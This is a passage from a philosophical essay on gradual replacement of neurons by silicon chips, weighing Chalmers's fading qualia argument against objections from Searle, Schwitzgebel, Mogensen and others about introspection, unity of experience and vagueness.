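Shiller's main reason for taking enbrainment seriously is that without some such condition, too many things may count as running a program. John Searle argued that one could interpret the molecules in a wall as running a word processor, if one matched the program's states to the wall's in a contrived enough way. Requiring a definite physical part for each part of the program would exclude the wall. Chalmers once suggested a similar requirement, that each component's state should depend on its own region of the system, though he did not fully endorse it.

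But this suggestion does not require a separate processor for each component. Each of the clerk's written records could have its own place on the desk, even though one clerk updates them all. The records also respond to one another in the right way, through the clerk, whereas the molecules in the wall would not change as the word processor does if someone pressed a different key. A conventional computer can meet the same standard if it keeps the state of each neuron in a fixed place in its memory.

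Shiller also distinguishes two kinds of functionalism. On the first, a mind is any set of things related in the right pattern, even if different hardware fills a role from one moment to the next. On the second, one starts with a system whose parts are real objects in their own right and asks whether they are related as the parts of a mind are. Enbrainment matters far more on the second view, but Shiller does not claim to have shown that it is correct.

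Hardware can be shared to different degrees, which is a difficulty for anyone who requires dedicated hardware. Suppose each chip in an artificial brain needs to update its state every millisecond, and a processor takes one microsecond to do this. One processor could then serve 1,000 neurons in turn, with a separate memory for each, and 10⁸ processors could serve all 10¹¹. Faster processors could each serve more neurons, and a fast enough one could serve them all. If every signal out of each block of neurons still arrived on time, the woman looking at the strawberry would give the same reports however many neurons shared a processor.

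Integrated information theory suggests that a shared processor might break up a large system. In one of the theory's six-unit examples, five units exchange signals through the sixth, and the largest complex contains only two units. Nobody has done the calculation for anything as complex as a brain. Enbrainment would decline gradually as the processors took on more neurons, and Shiller sets no minimum for having a mind.

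## Unnoticed loss of experience in a partly replaced brain

Suppose locally equivalent chips have replaced the units for spots 5 to 8 on the strawberry. The woman still says that all eight spots look the same red. Her words settle what she experiences only if a rational, conscious person who is paying attention cannot be badly wrong about her own experience.

Without that premise, she could be wrong in two ways. If chips cannot support experience, she might experience redness at spots 1 to 4 and nothing at the other four. If chips can support experience but cannot join it to experience that depends on neurons, she might experience redness at each of the eight spots without experiencing all eight together. She would give the same report in either case.

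### Why Chalmers trusts introspection

Chalmers treats the premise as an empirical claim about introspection, or how people attend to their own experiences. He says that in every familiar case, conscious beings with the necessary concepts can form reasonable judgements about their experience unless they are distracted or irrational.

Experience fades in everyday life, but Chalmers points out that the person's functioning then changes too. Someone who is falling asleep does not believe she is wide awake and having intense experiences. Dogs probably experience colour less richly than people do, and they can also tell fewer colours apart. Joe, the half-silicon man at the basketball game, would be different because his experience would fade while he could still discriminate every shade.

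The regularity is real, but all the evidence for it comes from brains made entirely of neurons. In those brains, experience and functioning may always change together, so that introspection never has to detect a change in one without the other. If so, introspection's good record is weak evidence about Joe.

### Searle's helpless patient

John Searle imagines a patient who goes blind while his voice reports seeing a red object. Unlike Joe, he notices the loss. He wants to cry out that he can see nothing, but he has lost control of what he says. If the same thing happened to the woman, she would see half the strawberry disappear and then hear herself describe it as red all over. Her case would not refute the introspection premise, because she would be right about her experience and only her words would be wrong.

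Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support these new beliefs and desires. The patient's remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have without the operation, when they would have helped to support ordinary thoughts about a red object. None of their activity corresponds to amazement or to a wish to cry out. Searle's patient is therefore unlike someone with locked-in syndrome, who is awake but almost completely paralysed. That person's wish to speak involves brain activity that does not reach the muscles.

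Searle could say that the same neurons support different beliefs when their neighbours are chips. Chalmers thinks a change of material might conceivably turn an experience of red into one of blue, but he finds it much harder to believe that it could turn enjoyment of a basketball game into the thought of being trapped in a horror film. His doubt seems right, because Searle's description preserves the patient's self-knowledge only by allowing beliefs to change when nothing about how the brain works has changed.

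Searle also considers a case in which the implants gradually paralyse the patient. Chalmers sets this case aside because the patient's brain would no longer have the same organisation.

### Blindness denial

Some people seem to be badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton's syndrome, which usually follows damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, blind people insist that they can see. Chalmers agrees that people who deny their blindness probably have no visual experience, but says that they are no longer fully rational. They confabulate, meaning they sincerely make things up. Joe is sensible in conversation and draws reasonable conclusions, so Chalmers thinks these cases are too different from Joe's to count against his premise.

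Mogensen thinks Chalmers still needs to explain why, if a person can be blind without noticing it, it is so much harder to accept that Joe could be. Part of the answer is that someone with Anton's syndrome gets things wrong that anyone else can check, such as how many fingers a doctor is holding up, while Joe would get them right. But this also makes Joe's error easier to understand. Everything he can check supports his belief that he sees normally, so he could hold it without being irrational.

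It is also uncertain what people with Anton's syndrome experience. Some may have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight, in which case they would be wrong about the source of their experiences but right that they have them.

Chalmers's reply depends on the claim that nothing is malfunctioning in Joe, since his parts do everything that the original parts did. According to Mogensen, Ned Block disputes this in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, arguing that Joe can naturally be said to have a malfunction because his introspective processes give completely false results. Saying that nothing can malfunction in a system with the right functional organisation would assume what Chalmers is trying to prove.

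A fuel gauge illustrates the disagreement. If someone disconnects it from the tank and connects it to a device that imitates a full tank, the gauge still works perfectly but its reading is false. Whether or not this counts as a malfunction, the gauge's good condition is no evidence that there is fuel in the tank. Likewise, Joe's normal functioning would show his judgements to be accurate only if experience could not change without a change in functioning. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers needs a firmer basis for his assumptions about introspection, but he would not be surprised if someone found one, since something bizarre is clearly going on in Joe's case.

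### Why her testimony would not persuade a doubter

A simple model shows how the woman's error could arise. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2010) imagines an introspection module near the front of the brain that receives signals from the visual cortex at the back. If a change to the visual cortex alters experience but not the signals sent to the module, the module will register no difference. This applies the signal rule from the discussion of Allsop's comparator to introspection.

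Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, use a similar model to criticise the philosopher Susan Schneider's Chip Test. In this test, surgeons replace a person's brain with chips, one small part at a time, and the person checks by introspection whether any experience has gone. If the person notices no loss by the end, this is supposed to be good evidence that the chips support consciousness. Schneider assumes only that the chips could do the same work as neurons at a larger scale, not that they would match neurons in every detail.

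Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test has an "audience problem". The people who need it would not believe a person with a fully silicon brain who said she was conscious. But anyone who distrusts her has little reason to trust the same claim from someone whose brain is almost entirely silicon.

Treating introspection as infallible does not make it a better test for loss of experience. Some philosophers think that a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about, so it cannot be false. On this view, a silicon person without experience does not introspect at all, although she produces the same words as someone who does. A doubter can then ask whether the half-silicon person is introspecting, or, if introspection is fallible, whether her introspection is accurate. Anyone who already believes that the silicon person is conscious does not need the test.

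Schwitzgebel (2024) applies this reasoning to Chalmers in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. We trust the reports at the beginning of the series, when the brain is all neurons, and the doubter distrusts them at the end, when it is all chips. Somewhere in between, we have to stop extending the trust forwards or the distrust backwards, and Schwitzgebel sees no reason to prefer one to the other.

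Chalmers suggests that the two cases differ. Robot has no experience, so there is in a sense nobody there to be wrong, whereas Joe is conscious and should know what he is experiencing. This difference is real, but the same kind of process produces what each of them says, and the doubter already thinks that process produces false statements in Robot. Chalmers would have to explain how a little experience could make the process accurate without changing anything it does.

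Schwitzgebel compares the switch between neural and silicon circuits to a device that turns the light from a red tree green before it reaches a viewer's eyes. The viewer would judge the tree to be green, but nobody would conclude that her eyesight was poor. He admits that an introspection module is a crude simplification. Perhaps what a person experiences is whatever the module represents. A surgeon would then have to replace the module itself to change the person's experience, but its silicon copy would represent everything as before, so the person would still be unable to notice. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), Schwitzgebel calls gradual replacement "exactly the sort of case where introspection should fail".

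These objections remove most of the support that the woman's testimony seemed to give, but they also raise doubts about introspection in ordinary brains. If introspection responds only to signals, each of us would believe that we had vivid experiences whether our neurons produced them or only sent the signals. Someone who accepts unnoticed loss in the half-silicon woman therefore needs another reason to trust their own belief that they have vivid experiences.

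Schwitzgebel leaves open the possibility that silicon could be conscious. He thinks it would be a suspicious coincidence if, among the many behaviourally sophisticated species that probably exist in the universe, only those made of the same materials as humans were conscious. That is a reason to expect consciousness in other materials, but it does not depend on what anyone would notice during an operation.

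### Being wrong about unity

If half of the strawberry were missing from the woman's experience, she might not see a hole. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but people who close one eye rarely notice a gap. A simple test can reveal the blind spot, because a small object disappears when its image falls there. No such test would reveal the woman's missing half, because she would correctly report any change at spots 5 to 8.

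The woman could be wrong about unity even more easily. If someone says one patch looks brighter than another, an experimenter can at least check whether they can tell the patches apart. A claim that two patches appear in one experience is harder to check, because behavioural tests reveal only access unity, which the woman has in full. She can compare any two spots, count them and describe them all in one sentence. So there is little evidence that people would notice a loss of phenomenal unity that left these abilities intact.

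In another post from 2025, Schwitzgebel says that introspection reliably reveals a bright red shape near the centre of vision, but is much less reliable about whether people constantly have experiences they are not attending to. Whether experience is unified seems more like the second question. Chalmers's premise is therefore more convincing when it rules out a faded or missing patch than when it rules out two separate experiences of red. If the woman's experience did split, each part might contain a vivid red, and her only mistake would be to think that the two parts belonged together.

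### Whether experience could vanish at once

Experience might stay vivid until one small replacement ended it. In that case, nobody would have to be wrong about a faded experience. Chalmers rejects this possibility because the fundamental laws of nature known so far contain no such sudden jumps.

Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, replies that gradual causes often have abrupt effects. If someone cuts the rope holding up a vase one fibre at a time, the rope eventually breaks and the vase smashes. But the rope breaks because each cut leaves the remaining fibres with more weight to carry. A locally equivalent chip leaves the other neurons with exactly the work they had before, so the sudden loss of experience would need some other explanation, which Aides does not supply.

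Sebastián and Martínez (2024) offer a mathematical model in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*. As Mogensen presents it, the vividness of experience, H, changes over time according to this equation:

dH/dt = LH + H³ – H⁵

L corresponds to the number of active neurons, on a scale that can go below zero. Vividness is steady when the right-hand side equals zero. One steady value is always H = 0. The others satisfy

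H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L)) / 2.

The stable positive value of H is 1 when L is 0, and it declines to about 0.71 as L falls to –0.25. If L falls any further, the number under the square root is negative, so H has no positive steady value and vividness drops to zero. Losing one more neuron could therefore end an experience that was still fairly vivid.

Mogensen's main objection is that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that experience obeys an equation like this. He also points out that H still passes through every value between 0.71 and 0. How quickly it does so depends on further assumptions. The smaller the step past the threshold, the more slowly the decline begins. If L is –0.2501, an H of 0.71 falls by only about 0.00007 per unit of time. The person's experience would fade for a while without their noticing, which is the result that sudden loss was supposed to avoid.

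Whether any positive value is stable does change abruptly in the model. Perhaps a person is conscious only if some quantity is at a stable value. Mogensen answers that this quantity cannot be vividness, because any vividness above zero means there is some experience. It is unclear what else the quantity could be.

He is less persuaded by Chalmers's objection that sudden loss would let someone switch a whole field of experience off and on. Some scientists think ordinary consciousness consists of separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, nobody notices the gaps, because nobody is conscious during them. The woman might likewise fail to notice a complete interruption. Chalmers's example of an apple that alternates between red and blue is harder to dismiss, because the person looking at it is conscious throughout.

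### An experience that is neither present nor absent

Mogensen has his own way to avoid both fading and sudden loss. He starts from a biological theory that an experience is a certain pattern of brain activity, just as water is liquid H₂O and not any drinkable, transparent substance. Evidence suggests that conscious experience involves coordinated activity across widely separated groups of neurons. So suppose that Chalmers's experience of the basketball game is one such brain-wide pattern, N, and that any different experience would be a different brain-wide pattern.

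As chips replace his neurons, the pattern of signals stays the same and only the material changes. It becomes less clear whether the pattern is still one of *brain* activity, since no exact number of neurons makes something a brain. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it is indeterminate whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else.

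The series then has three stretches. At first, the person determinately has the original vivid experience. Later, it is indeterminate whether he has that experience, but he determinately has no other. Finally, he determinately has no experience. Joe is in the middle stretch, so he does not see a tepid pink and call it bright red.

To see how this avoids a sudden loss, suppose people could reasonably draw the line for a brain anywhere from 30 to 70 percent neurons. On one theory of vagueness, a statement is true if it holds for every such line, false if it holds for none, and otherwise neither. If all the lines count equally, "Joe has the original experience" holds for three quarters of them when 60 percent of his neurons remain, and for half when 50 percent remain. The statement gradually becomes less true, but the experience it describes stays just as vivid, so it does not fade in Chalmers's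 sense. No one can truly say of any particular neuron that replacing it ended the experience.

Mogensen can even keep the introspection premise, because it is about conscious subjects, and nobody in the series is both determinately conscious and wrong about his experience. Joe may say that he is definitely conscious when it is indeterminate whether he is, but we have no uncontroversial cases of indeterminate consciousness from which to learn what such a person would say.

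Many philosophers, including Chalmers, think consciousness cannot have borderline cases, because either there is something it is like to be Joe or there isn't. Mogensen replies that there are few explicit arguments for this. If consciousness evolved gradually, it is hard to believe that a sharp line separates the first conscious animals from their parents. He adds that anyone who thinks consciousness is a kind of brain activity should expect it to be vague, because "brain activity" is a vague term.

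The point about evolution doesn't give Mogensen's view enough support. The first borderline animals presumably had, at most, very simple experiences, but the view requires it to be indeterminate whether Joe is enjoying a loud, colourful basketball game in full detail or experiencing nothing at all. This is the view's main drawback, and borderline worms would make it only slightly easier to accept.

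### Ever fainter handwriting

Some philosophers hold that vague words have exact boundaries which nobody can discover. If they are right, replacing one particular neuron turns Joe's brain into something else and ends his experience. Even on the theory of vagueness described earlier, it is true that *some* replacement ends the experience, although it is not true of any particular one. Mogensen therefore also tries to make sudden loss seem less strange.

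He imagines writing "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again down a page, pressing more lightly each time until there is no sentence at all. The vehicle, the thing that carries the content, fades, but the content stays the same. As long as the sentence can be read, it describes the socks as bright yellow.

Experiences also have content, since they present the world as being a certain way. Mogensen suggests that chips might degrade the vehicle of Joe's experience without altering its content. The uniforms would keep looking bright red to him until the experience disappeared. People also find it hard to attend to an experience apart from what it presents. Someone who tries to examine her experience of a blue sky usually ends up attending to the blue of the sky. So if Joe failed to notice that the vehicle had weakened, he would not be strangely out of touch with his experience.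 Schwitzgebel similarly doubts that tepid pink is a good picture of faded consciousness, because experiences of pink and red differ in what they present, not in how much experience there is.

The analogy shows that a gradual change can have an abrupt end without any mysterious new law. It is less clear what corresponds to the faintness of the ink. If a weaker vehicle makes some difference to what it is like to be Joe, he is overlooking something about his experience after all, though perhaps something hard to notice. If it makes no difference, only the brain has degraded, and the experience goes from completely vivid to nothing in one step. Mogensen is willing to accept that step, but it is what Chalmers objected to.

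### Replacing only the visual neurons

A surgeon might replace all the neurons that encode visual information and leave the others alone. On a biological theory, one would expect the patient to lose his visual experience without noticing and keep his other experiences, such as hearing and pain. If so, he would be determinately conscious but badly wrong about his experience, and Mogensen's reply to Chalmers would fail.

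Mogensen avoids this by arguing from phenomenal holism, which is the first step below, to a claim about the brain that he calls neural holism:

1. Each part of a total experience is conscious only because it belongs to some total experience.
2. A total experience is a pattern of activity that binds together groups of neurons across the brain.
3. The parts of the experience are the parts of this pattern that encode sights, sounds and so on.
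4. So the activity that encodes a sound is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern of that kind.

Someone with a biological theory would naturally accept the second and third steps. If the fourth is true, the patient's neurons for sound cannot sustain his experience of the crowd by themselves. He has the entire experience, including the visual part, if the neurons and chips together still count as a brain, and none of it if they do not. If it is indeterminate whether they count as a brain, it is also indeterminate whether he hears anything.

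People who lose their sight through damage to the visual cortex can still hear. Mogensen says their remaining neurons form a complete brain-wide pattern that lacks visual information. In the surgeon's patient, the whole assembly still encodes visual information, so there is no separate pattern without it.

But the patient's remaining neurons are still connected to one another, and it is not obvious why they could not form a smaller whole. The chips would then be part of its surroundings, like the eyes. Mogensen needs a reason to think that only the larger whole, which includes the chips, could be conscious. One reason is that the visual chips are closely integrated with everything else, but the retina also sends the brain detailed visual information, and few people would count it as part of the conscious whole.

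There are good arguments for phenomenal holism. It explains why a person's experiences at one time are unified, and it fits theories on which consciousness depends on activity across the whole brain. Chalmers accepts it, with some qualifications. Mogensen concludes that Chalmers therefore cannot use the Fading Qualia Argument against biological theories.

A defender of the argument could give up holism. One reason to do so is Victor Lamme's theory that activity within a small region at the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience, which would mean that the parts of an experience could be conscious on their own. But the processes by which people report their experiences might not have access to activity in such a region, so Lamme's theory is also a reason to doubt that people always know what they are experiencing. Mogensen allows that there may be ways out of this dilemma. For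 example, the philosopher Geoffrey Lee has argued against holism without relying on a theory like Lamme's.

### How holism reverses the binding objection

Allsop infers from the unity of experience that a person would notice if one part of it differed from the rest. On Mogensen's view, unity prevents such a difference from arising. If each part of an experience is conscious only because the whole is, a chip cannot remove one patch of redness and leave the others in place, so the comparator has no mismatch within the person's experience to find.

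This is how the main views would describe the woman when four chips have replaced the units for spots 5 to 8:

| View | Her experience | What one has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Experience depends only on organisation | Redness at all eight spots | A clerk updating written records could sustain the same experience |
| She loses part of it without noticing | Redness at spots 1 to 4 only | Introspection would seem the same whether or not the experience was there |
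| She notices but cannot say so (Searle) | Redness at spots 1 to 4 only | Her beliefs change although nothing in the working of her brain does |
| Experience is a brain-wide pattern (Mogensen) | Redness at all eight spots | Later in the series, it is indeterminate whether she has a vivid experience |

Mogensen's view implies, as Chalmers's does, that the patient has the whole experience at this stage, including redness at the spots that depend on chips. Almost all of her brain still consists of neurons, so it clearly counts as a brain. The two views disagree only after many more operations.

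This result is awkward for anyone who doubts that silicon can contribute to experience. If visual neurons are a small enough share of the brain, a surgeon could replace all of them with chips and the woman would still see the strawberry as red. The chips would support her visual experience as well as the neurons had, as long as enough neurons remained elsewhere. Someone drawn to a biological theory because redness seems to depend on the chemistry of particular cells would have to give up that reason for it.

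The view also implies that replacing the neurons involved in one experience can affect another that seems to have little to do with it. Suppose the woman has a headache, and every neuron involved in pain is original. If surgeons replace enough neurons elsewhere in her brain, it becomes indeterminate whether her head hurts. She would still complain of a headache, and her doctors could find no change in the activity of her pain neurons.
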